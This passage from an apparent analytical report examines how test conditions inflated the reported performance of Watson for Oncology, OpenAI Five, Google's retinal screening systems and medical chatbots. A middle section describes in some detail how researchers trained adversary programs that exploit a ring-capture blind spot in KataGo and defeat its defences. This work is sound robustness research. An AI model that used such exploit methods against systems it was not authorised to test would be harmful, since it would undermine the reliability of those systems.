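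Lynda Chin, who led the project, described its difficulties to the medical news site STAT, whose investigation Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to process the acronyms, shorthand, mistakes and varied writing styles in medical records, which she said was "a lot harder than anyone thought". The team also ran short of data. Chin said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients are not many for finding subgroups that respond differently to a drug.

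Other causes included the project's switch from leukaemia to lung cancer and the hospital's change of records software, which left Watson incompatible with the new system. The University of Texas audit that exposed the spending dealt with purchasing procedures, and the auditors expressly gave no opinion on Watson's abilities. IBM made the same point in its reply, which Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017) prints in full. IBM also cited a figure from the audit of 90% accuracy in supporting lung cancer decisions.

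The cancellation is therefore poor evidence of the quality of Watson's advice. Chin's account of the records is more useful because it identifies a difficulty the quiz could not have revealed. Jeopardy! clues can be devious, but someone has edited them for broadcast, whereas a doctor's note may leave out a fact, misstate it or abbreviate it in a way only colleagues would recognise.

### A different system under the same name

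IBM's commercial product, Watson for Oncology, came from a separate partnership with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It labels each possible treatment for a patient green (recommended), amber (for consideration) or red (not recommended). By the time STAT investigated the product in 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it.

The Jeopardy! system found its own answers in a library of text and learned to rank them by training on questions with known answers. Watson for Oncology got its recommendations from about two dozen Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors, who specified how to treat patients with particular characteristics. It searched the medical literature only for supporting studies and background. It did not learn from patients' outcomes, such as whether those on one drug lived longer than those on another.

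STAT's reporters watched three of the hospital's specialists and five IBM engineers work through options for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One of the doctors, Marisa Kollmeier, said they lacked evidence and didn't have a randomised trial to support every decision. Andrew Seidman, a lead trainer, defended relying on the hospital's preferences, calling them "a very unapologetic bias" based on vast experience. Where trials are missing, the judgement of specialists who have seen thousands of patients may be the best guide available. But a system trained this way passes on one hospital's judgement, so the quality of its advice depends on how well that judgement suits other patients.

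The Jeopardy! system and Watson for Oncology worked very differently, and nobody gave the same system both tests, so Watson for Oncology's troubles are not a measured drop in performance from the quiz to medicine. The mistake was to infer medical competence from the quiz win. That inference assumed that Jeopardy! measured a general ability to master any body of knowledge, a claim about construct validity that neither the match nor the TREC experiment supported.

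It is hard to say how much confidence in the product came from the quiz and how much from years of advertising. Some users misunderstood it. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that Watson gave them "a worldwide consultation", and the head of a New Jersey hospital group believed it drew on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer.

### Agreement with doctors

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with local doctors. STAT found agreement rates ranging from about 33%, in an unpublished Danish study, to 96% for some cancers elsewhere. The Danish hospital decided not to buy the system, and one of its doctors complained that Watson gave American studies too much weight.

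In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies and also reported a wide range of agreement, from 23.2% to 95.83%. The highest figure comes from 24 ovarian cancer patients in China. The same study found 11.9% agreement among 42 stomach cancer patients, a figure that is in the review's table but outside its stated range.

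Part of the variation comes from how researchers counted agreement. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled seven studies with complete data on 1,738 patients. The doctors' choice was one of Watson's green options in 55% of cases. If amber options also count, the figure is 84%.

Some researchers also left patients out. A Chinese lung cancer study dropped 33 of its 182 patients because Watson didn't support their cases, then reported 65.8% agreement among the other 149. That is about 98 patients, or 54% of all 182. Leaving out unsupported cases is reasonable when measuring the quality of the advice the system gives, but a hospital deciding how many of its patients the system could help needs the lower figure.

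The best-known favourable result comes from Manipal Hospitals in India. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, notes an "impressive" 93% agreement between Watson and an expert panel on breast cancer, of which 62 percentage points were green recommendations and 31 were amber. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers compared the panel's original decisions with Watson's advice from 2016, then had the panel review the cases where they disagreed without knowing which advice was Watson's. A second review was fair because treatments had changed in the meantime, but the panel didn't re-examine the cases where they agreed, so the procedure could only raise the score. Healthcare IT News' *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds* reported 90% agreement for the same hospital, but 73% in a separate retrospective analysis.

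Even a carefully counted agreement rate is weak evidence of whether the advice is good, because systems with the same rate can be much better or much worse than the doctors. Suppose that every patient has one right treatment, that doctors choose it 80% of the time, and that the system agrees with them 80% of the time. The system could be right in 100% of cases if it disagreed only where the doctors were wrong and picked the right treatment each time. If it disagreed only where they were right, it would repeat all their mistakes and add as many of its own, so it would be right in 60% of cases.

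Doctors' agreement with Watson can also change without any change in the quality of its advice. In South Korea, agreement on advanced colorectal cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after the health system began paying for newer biological drugs. Doctors switched to them, while Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy. The earlier figure was higher partly because of what patients could afford. In the Chinese lung cancer study, the researchers estimated that adding two locally used treatments to Watson's options would have raised agreement from 65.8% to 93.2%.

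Doctors may also agree with Watson because they follow its advice. Wu and colleagues list an American result in which doctors new to breast cancer agreed with Watson 62.5% of the time before seeing its advice and 87.9% afterwards. Agreement among the breast cancer experts stayed at 80.8%.

At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. This may have been the product's most valuable use, because the alternative was treatment by generalists. But the agreement does not show whether the advice was right, since nobody there had the training to challenge it.

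A few studies measured survival, which is a much better outcome to study. In one, stomach cancer patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for an average of 30.0 months, against 16.4 months for the others. But these studies didn't assign treatment at random. Wu and colleagues caution that in colorectal cancer, advanced disease was associated with both lower agreement with Watson and shorter survival, so the patients whose treatment differed may have been sicker to begin with.

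### The internal documents and the replies

*IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (STAT, 2018) reports on parts of two presentations that Andrew Norden, then IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had given the previous summer. The presentations described multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect recommendations that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found. In one, Watson suggested chemotherapy with the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors shouldn't give it to patients with serious bleeding. An agreement rate would count this error the same as a disagreement over two equally good drugs.

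Norden put much of the blame on the training. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on "synthetic" cases, patients they had invented. IBM had decided without statistical advice how many cases to use, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Invented patients can help teach a system about rare situations, but only if someone checks that they resemble real ones.

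He also criticised the agreement studies, which he said IBM had "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He warned that a rigorous study at that point could be "embarrassing at best". In public, he had dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling the product, comparing such a trial to a randomised trial of parachutes.

Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the bevacizumab recommendation was part of system testing and had not gone to a real patient. The documents contain no reports of harm to patients. The hospital said that the developers first used historical cases, but that IBM found synthetic ones more suitable, partly because old records don't reflect the newest standards of care. It added that the treating doctor always had to make the final decision.

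IBM told STAT that it had improved the product through 11 software releases in the previous year, including by adding national treatment guidelines. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) quotes a company statement that called the report "not an accurate or timely representation" and said that 230 hospitals used IBM's cancer and genomics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. The updates may well have fixed some of the faults Norden described a year earlier. The patient count is a measure of how widely the products were used and doesn't show whether patients did better as a result.

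A doctor at Jupiter told IBM that the hospital couldn't use Watson for most cases. By 2018, more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or scaled back their Watson cancer projects, according to the trade magazine MM+M.

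## OpenAI Five: beating Dota 2 champions with most characters removed

In April 2019, OpenAI's system OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2, by two games to none, in a match that left out 100 of the game's 117 characters. This was a bigger restriction than in Watson's television quiz, which left out two minor kinds of clue. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) call Five the first AI system to beat world champions at an esport. Irpan (2019) noted in a blog post that one ranking then had OG only 11th in the world, but thought this made little difference because Five had also beaten other professional teams.

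In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities. Players earn gold, partly by killing computer-controlled soldiers called creeps, and spend it on items that strengthen their hero. Players see only the parts of the map near their team's units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes. Before it begins, the teams take turns choosing heroes in a process called the draft.

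OpenAI Five learned by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards for success. It began with random moves and played against itself, facing its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. By the time it met OG, it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2.

### Which restrictions OpenAI lifted

| Match | Heroes | Couriers | Also missing | Result |
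|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018, staff and audience teams | The same five on both sides | Several, invulnerable | Wards, Roshan, invisibility, illusions | Won all four |
| 5 August 2018, commentators and former professionals | Pool of 18 | Five, invulnerable | Illusions, two items | Won two of three |
| 22–23 August 2018, professionals | Line-ups set by a third party | One, mortal | Illusions, two items | Lost both |
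| 13 April 2019, OG | Pool of 17 | One, mortal | Illusions and similar items | Won both |

Wards are items that reveal part of the map, and Roshan is a powerful monster that belongs to neither side. OpenAI (2018) called both central to professional play in its first post on the system. It added them within weeks, and added two other missing items, Bottle and Divine Rapier, in October and November. Berner and colleagues list only two differences from the ordinary game that remained by the match against OG: the small pool of heroes, and the removal of items that let a player control several units at once.

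The courier rule had the clearest effect on how Five played. Couriers carry items from the shop to the heroes. Normally a team shared one, and the enemy could kill it, but in the early matches each hero had its own invulnerable courier. These kept delivering healing items, so Five's heroes could keep attacking when they would otherwise have had to retreat. OpenAI traced Five's "signature high-pressure playstyle" to this rule, so Five had adapted to the test conditions, as had the driverless cars whose software relied on empty pavements.

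OpenAI Five lost both games at The International, the annual world championship, after less than a week of training with a single courier. OpenAI didn't blame the new courier rule for the losses, and the match records support that view. Five had already lost two of three private games to Team Secret, a professional team, on 9 August, when it still had the extra couriers. OpenAI (2019) attributed Five's later victory over OG to eight times as much training computation.

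Throughout the project, Five had the advantage of receiving game data directly instead of interpreting the screen. It received about 16,000 numbers at once, describing information available to a human player, who would have to click around the map to check some of it. OpenAI wanted to study planning rather than vision, and drawing every frame would have required many times more computation. Five's average reaction time rose from 80 milliseconds in June 2018 to 217 in the final version, close to the 250 typical of people.

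Hand-written scripts also chose which items to buy and controlled the courier. The scripts were probably a handicap, since Berner and colleagues thought Five could eventually have done better without them. They didn't believe that the differences in information between Five and human players significantly biased the comparison, but no match tested this by making Five play from the screen.

### Counting the line-ups

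The hero limit was the largest restriction, and OpenAI never lifted it. With a pool of n heroes, the first team can have any 5 of the n, and the second any 5 of those left. Writing C(n, 5) for the number of ways to choose 5 things from n, the number of possible line-ups is:

C(n, 5) × C(n − 5, 5)

With 17 heroes, there are 6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896 ways to pick two opposing teams of five with no hero repeated. With 117 heroes, there are about 168 million × 134 million, or 2.25 × 10¹⁶, which is 4.6 billion times as many.

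The small hero pool made the draft much easier. Five's network constantly estimated its chance of winning, so OpenAI could run it on the opening moments of every possible line-up and store the estimates. A program then searched these for the hero that would give Five the best chance of winning, assuming its opponents replied with their strongest picks. Irpan noted that this method wouldn't work with the full pool, and that Five would have to learn to draft instead.

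The line-up count exaggerates how much harder play becomes with more heroes, because someone who knows what a hero can do can use that knowledge in many line-ups. The number of pairs of heroes that might have to fight or cooperate is probably a better guide, and it rises about fifty times, from 136 to 6,786. In any case, very few ordinary games use only the 17 heroes. Even if each of the ten players had a 50% chance of picking one of them, independently of the others, all ten would do so in only about one game in 1,000.

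The August 2018 match suggests how much the draft can matter. After the first game's draft, Five's network estimated a 95% chance of winning, though human observers thought the sides about even. Five won that game and the next. For the third, OpenAI let the audience choose Five's heroes, and they deliberately chose bad ones. OpenAI (2018) reports that the network estimated a 2.9% chance before play began, and Five lost to the same team. The loss suggests that some of Five's success came from a draft it could compute almost exhaustively. It isn't evidence of a special weakness in Five, because bad heroes would have handicapped human players too.

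### Training with more heroes

OpenAI spent several weeks training Five with up to 25 heroes. This version reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. OpenAI hadn't had time to find out why, but suggested that the network might be too small or that the new heroes needed more training to catch up with the old ones.

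Berner and colleagues later reported a more encouraging experiment, in which expanding the pool from 17 heroes to 80 slowed learning by only about 20% in the early stages of training. They hypothesised that a system could reach a similarly high level with the larger pool after about 20% more training, but warned that the slowdown might get worse later on. To make the comparison fair, they used only the smallest set of heroes in the evaluation games. The experiment therefore measured how much the extra heroes slowed learning of the original ones, and gave little evidence of how well the system played the new ones.

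According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), a system from the Chinese company Tencent handled 40 of the 113 heroes in *Honor of Kings*, a similar but simpler mobile game. That allows about 214 billion line-ups, more than 40,000 times as many as Five's pool of 17 heroes. For the draft, Tencent used a search that samples promising choices instead of checking them all. Such methods could therefore handle more than 17 heroes, though Tencent's system still left out most of the heroes in an easier game.

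### Restrictions as stages in research

Inverse, an online magazine, complained in 2018 that OpenAI had "dumbed down the rules". OpenAI's defence was that most of the restrictions covered parts of the game it had not integrated yet. Engineers commonly build a simple version of a system first and add complexity gradually, and OpenAI's record over the following ten months largely supports its defence.

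The restrictions also mattered less for OpenAI's question, which was whether planning over such long games required fundamentally new algorithms. Many researchers, including some at OpenAI, had expected that it would. Five learned to do it with existing algorithms and far more computation, and a game with seventeen heroes is enough to show that. OpenAI also used the same training system to teach a robotic hand to turn a block, so the method worked on a very different task too.

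Five also showed some flexibility in that it could play alongside people without further training, though it had trained only with copies of itself as teammates. OpenAI had expected such cooperation to need dedicated training. The evidence is mostly testers' impressions, which were favourable.

The defence is weaker for the claim that Five beat the champions at Dota 2. In June 2018, OpenAI itself wrote that the hero limit made the game "very different" from elite play, where teams draft from more than 100 heroes. It retired Five from competition after the OG match and a final public trial, so the last stage never took place.

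### The public trial

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online to find out whether people could exploit it. The hero limit still applied, but players could try any strategy within it. Berner and colleagues report 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. OpenAI Five won 7,215 (99.4%), and 29 teams won the other 42.

Five's wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Without them, Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games (99.0%). People often quit because they were losing, so excluding every abandoned game understates Five's performance.

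GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games. One team later won ten in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the team avoided group fights, at which Five excelled, and spread out to attack buildings in different parts of the map. The players killed creeps before these reached their base, which kept their buildings hard to damage. They also used invisibility to escape, and Five was slow to defend its main building.

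OpenAI had allowed invisibility in the game by August 2018, so Five had months of practice with it. But including a case in a test or in training doesn't guarantee that the system learns to handle it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, thought that Five could still learn to deal with invisibility, but that more training wouldn't fix weaknesses in the scripted parts. He also stressed that nobody had found an easy trick of the kind that beats conventional game bots.

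An earlier OpenAI bot had done worse in the same kind of test. In 2017 it played a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and beat several top professionals, one of whom called it unbeatable. OpenAI then let visitors to The International try to beat it by any means possible. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three kinds of winning strategy that they found in more than 1,000 games. In one, the player repeatedly lured the bot's creeps into a chase around the map until the bot's undefended tower fell.

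### Typical opponents and determined ones

These results involve two kinds of strength. A system's average-case strength is its average chance of beating the opponents it usually meets. Its worst-case strength is its lowest chance of winning against any possible opponent. Suppose a system always loses to one trick and otherwise always wins. If one opponent in 200 knows the trick, the system wins 99.5% of its games. Once every opponent has learned the trick, it wins none, although the system hasn't changed.

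Coverage is therefore a poor guide to performance when an opponent can choose the cases. A situation that comes up by chance in one game in 10,000 can come up in every game against an opponent who benefits from it. N0tail, a member of OG, expected something similar after losing to Five. He thought his team would win at least one of five further games, and would win very reliably if it could play 50, but it never got to play them.

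In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) automated the search for such a weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its moves but had no access to the network's internal values.

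The first adversary caused KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without searching ahead. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack. The researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until just before the capture.

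The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo set to 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how much KataGo searches. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by being better at Go. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

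KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This soon neutralised the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games against the updated program at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defence and two others. Each time, they trained a new adversary against the defended program, which then played with 65,536 visits:

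| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The third program was weaker than the others for the same amount of search, so the percentages aren't an exact ranking of the defences. All three lost to variations on the ring attack that a human player could easily counter. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version, though only when KataGo searched much less. Defending against any one known attack took little compute, and the defences made new attacks harder to find, but as of 2024 nobody had fixed the weakness.

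Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practises against itself meets only opponents with its own blind spots. Five trained in much the same way, although OpenAI varied the starting conditions, heroes and items to expose it to more situations. It is unknown whether Five had a comparable blind spot. Its public trial lasted four days, and the players had no copy of Five to train an adversary against. KataGo had been in public use for about three years, including by professionals, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their search.

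## Medical AI tested without unreadable images and without patients

Researchers have tested software that finds eye disease in photographs and chatbots that answer health questions much more thoroughly than Watson for Oncology. Early scores in both fields were close to those of doctors, or better. But the best-known scores for eye software excluded photographs that were too poor to read, and the chatbots' scores came from exam questions, with no patients involved. Later studies included unreadable photographs and real people, which makes it possible to estimate how much each exclusion affected the scores.

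Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but doctors can usually prevent that if they find the damage early, so people with diabetes need regular checks even when they see well. In a screening programme, a nurse or technician photographs the retina, and a trained grader, or an AI system in the grader's place, decides whether the patient should see a specialist.

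Two numbers describe how well a screening test works. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

### Google's 2016 study

Google trained a neural network on 128,175 retinal photographs graded by 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) tested the network on two further sets of photographs. It had to find cases that need a specialist, meaning at least moderate retinopathy or signs of swelling near the centre of the retina. At the setting intended for screening, the network had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4% on photographs from American screening sites, and 96.1% and 93.9% on a French set called Messidor-2.

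These results cover only photographs that most of the graders considered fully readable. This excluded 1,158 of the 9,946 photographs in the American set, or about 12%, but only 3 of the 1,748 in Messidor-2. About a quarter of the training photographs that graders had checked for quality were not fully readable. Messidor-2, which other research groups were already using to compare systems, had the smallest share of such photographs.

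Gulshan and colleagues also ran an analysis that kept the unreadable photographs and counted them as cases to refer. Sensitivity hardly changed, at 96.7%, but specificity fell to 84.0%. The network wrongly flagged about 1,270 photographs for referral, compared with about 530 in the first analysis, probably because it now had to judge readability as well as disease and rejected some photographs that the ophthalmologists could read. The paper reports both analyses, but its abstract gives only the more favorable first one.

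### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses sent photographs away for grading, and the results could take ten weeks. An early study on Thai data, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme, all of them readable. The algorithm's sensitivity was 97%, against 74% for the human graders, and its specificity was 96%, against 98%.

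*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) then studied how nurses at eleven Thai clinics used Google's system on their patients. Over eight months of visits, the researchers watched screenings and interviewed the nurses. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had designed it to reject photographs below a certain quality to keep its answers accurate, but nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

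The clinics told patients with rejected photographs to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses thought the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes and wasted time trying to retake or edit them. Because the system ran on remote computers, slow internet connections caused queues. One nurse said that in the first two hours of a morning "we could only screen 10 patients".

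Rejecting a photograph is like Watson not answering a difficult clue, except that somebody still has to examine the patient. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 80 have the disease, with a system that has 97% sensitivity and 95% specificity on readable photographs. If the system can read every photograph, the clinic refers about 78 of the 80 to a specialist, along with 46 healthy people. Now suppose the system rejects the photographs of a fifth of the patients, sick and healthy alike, and the clinic refers all of them. The clinic still refers about 78 of the 80, so someone who checked only for missed disease would notice nothing wrong. But it also refers about 221 healthy people: 184 whose photographs were rejected and 37 false alarms. Specificity across everyone screened falls to 76%, although the software is as accurate as before on the photographs it reads.

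Much of this depended on the clinic's procedures, which were easier to change than the network. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team stopped automatically referring patients whose images were rejected and had eye specialists review the images alongside the medical records first. Another remedy is to warn the photographer immediately when an image is poor. *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* describes a test of this on 1,294 people over 65. The software rated 28.7% of the first photographs low quality, but 71.6% of the second attempts were good enough, which left about 8% unreadable. Replacing the poor photographs with the better ones raised sensitivity to mild disease from 78.5% to 87.6%.

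The tool also had benefits in Thailand. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Nurses could also tell patients about positive results immediately, which sped up referrals.

The system was also accurate in Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, against 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. Specificity was about 95% for both. Beede writes that the interviews and observations ran alongside a study of the system's performance in clinics, which was probably this one. If so, the accuracy figures and the nurses' frustrations come from the same project, and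 the 2022 results are not proof that Google had since fixed the earlier problems.

The 2022 study also excluded some people, including those whose eyes the staff could not photograph at all. It referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), including those with unreadable images or poor eyesight as well as those with suspected retinopathy. In a country with 200 retinal specialists, the number of referrals matters as much as the system's sensitivity.

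### Intention-to-screen analysis

Researchers running drug trials often use an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every patient in the group they were assigned to, even if they stop taking the drug. Otherwise a drug with unpleasant side effects might look better than it is, because the people it suited least would have dropped out of the results. An intention-to-screen analysis applies the same principle to a diagnostic test. It includes everyone who came to be screened, even those for whom the test gave no answer. Researchers have to decide how to count a missing answer, and the sensible choice is to count it according to what the clinic would do with the patient.

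*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor, on people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. IDx, the company that makes the system, paid for the trial. Staff who had never photographed an eye got four hours of training. An independent centre graded separate, more detailed images taken by expert photographers.

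Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 lacked a full grading from the centre, and another 33 had photographs that the system could not read. That left 819. The system flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. Among the 33 with unreadable photographs, 10 had the disease and 23 did not. The results can be recalculated with those people included:

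| What happens to the 33 people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 173 ÷ 198 = 87.4% | 556 ÷ 621 = 89.5% |
| Referred to a specialist | 183 ÷ 208 = 88.0% | 556 ÷ 644 = 86.3% |
| Sent home as if healthy | 173 ÷ 208 = 83.2% | 579 ÷ 644 = 89.9% |

The trial's goal for sensitivity was 85%, so the system would have fallen short if clinics had sent these patients home. If clinics had referred them, sensitivity would have been slightly higher than the published figure and specificity about three points lower. Abràmoff and colleagues describe the study design as intent-to-screen, but their main analysis includes only people with a valid result from both the system and the grading centre. They did calculate a worst case for the 40 people without a grading, in which sensitivity fell to 80.7%.

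The effect is small here because few photographs remained unreadable. Staff could try up to three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try three more times. Nearly a quarter of participants needed the drops. A busy clinic that skipped those steps would have more than 33 people with unreadable photographs, and they would not be a random selection. Of the 73 people left out of the main analysis, 48% had a clouded lens or one that graders could not assess, compared with 10% of those included.

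An almost identical version of the system had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, about ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues give several explanations. The trial's graders saw more than twice as much of the retina as the system did, and saw it in three dimensions, so they could find disease that its photographs didn't show. Newly trained staff took poorer pictures than expert photographers, and recruiting patients in advance avoided some of the selection that goes into a laboratory dataset. Part of the drop therefore comes from a stricter answer key and would have occurred even with the same patients and cameras.

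### Seven systems on veterans' photographs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a screening programme in which optometrists and ophthalmologists grade photographs remotely. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven commercial systems on 311,604 of the programme's photographs, from 23,724 patients in Seattle and Atlanta. They gave the systems every photograph, whatever its quality. All seven systems were already in clinical use somewhere or had a regulator's approval. Lee and colleagues had invited 23 companies, but only five took part, on the understanding that nobody would reveal which company made which system.

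Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and specificity from 60% to 84%. These sensitivities are not directly comparable with Google's 97.5%, because the two studies counted different cases as needing referral. The VA refers patients with any sign of retinopathy, however mild, and this study also counted unreadable photographs as cases to refer. Of the 8,465 screening visits that the systems should have flagged, 46% had unreadable photographs, 39% showed mild disease, and 15% showed the moderate or worse disease that Google's study tested for. A system could therefore score badly because it tried to read poor photographs or missed signs as slight as one tiny haemorrhage, while still catching most of the serious disease.

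Lee and colleagues had experts regrade a sample of 735 visits, which gives a clearer picture of the serious cases. Among readable photographs showing moderate or worse disease, the VA's own graders missed none, and three of the seven systems did about as well. Three others were significantly worse. One system missed about 26% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, which is a dangerous failure. A hospital that chose a system because of Google's published results, or the general reputation of such systems, could have bought that one.

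The share of visits that produced unreadable photographs also differed between the two cities, at 16.2% in Seattle and 2.5% in Atlanta, although both used the same model of camera. Atlanta's staff routinely widened patients' pupils, had extensive training and retook poor pictures. Lee and colleagues think that the patients' different ethnic backgrounds may also have affected image quality. The hospital partly controlled coverage in this case, and a benchmark that drops unreadable pictures would have hidden the benefit of Atlanta's extra work.

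*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* cites a similar problem with a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed 67% of cases despite strong results in internal tests.

### Eye screening in 2025 and 2026

AI eye screening has become a routine service in some places. Hassidim and Chou (2026), in *Google Research at The Check Up*, report that Google's partners in India, Thailand and Australia have used its system for more than a million screenings, some with results in two minutes. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics for IDx-DR. Like IBM's count of patients for Watson, these figures measure use, not benefit, though the evidence of accuracy is much better for eye screening than for Watson.

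Companies also continue to test new products on patients instead of stored pictures. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, evaluated the AEYE-DS system in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the system's maker. Researchers can also audit a system after release. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, American ophthalmologists graded photographs from 4,537 people, a random sample of roughly 1% of those Google's system had screened at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. Such an audit can pick up problems with new cameras or new groups of patients that no trial before release could include.

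Evidence about patients' sight is still scarce. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review, observes that most studies measure diagnostic accuracy and few are trials of patient outcomes. A correct referral helps only if the patient can get to the specialist and receives treatment.

### Chatbots and the people who consult them

A medical exam question describes a patient in a paragraph. Its writer has already chosen the relevant symptoms and test results, used the correct terms and, usually, listed the possible answers. People who ask an AI about their symptoms at home have to decide for themselves which ones to mention and what to make of the reply.

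Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, and colleagues at Oxford tested what difference this makes in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a 2025 preprint that Nature Medicine published in revised form in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had written. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use.

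| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. They did worse at naming a relevant condition; the control group's odds of naming one were about 1.8 times as high.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, participants often left out details the model needed, such as where a pain was or how bad it was, and the model's replies didn't always include questions about them. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in around two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, compared with 94.9% when given the whole scenario. The second loss was at least as large as the first. Participants often left a correct suggestion out of their final answer.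 The models' replies tended to list several possibilities, some right and some wrong, and participants had no good way to choose among them.

Neither of the usual substitutes for human testing would have predicted this. The models did well on exam questions about the same conditions, but those scores poorly predicted how users would do. The researchers also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, much more often than the real participants, and did not reliably find the same scenarios difficult. Simulated patients probably describe symptoms more completely than people do and are better at picking out the important part of a reply, since they are language models too.

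The participants in the experiment were acting out a written case, so they were not in pain or frightened, and they could not answer a follow-up question about a symptom that the scenario didn't mention. Someone who is really ill knows more about the illness and has more reason to keep asking, but may also be too unwell or upset to explain it clearly. It is hard to say whether real patients would have done better or worse. The comparison with the control group is more reliable than the percentages, because both groups worked from the same scenarios.

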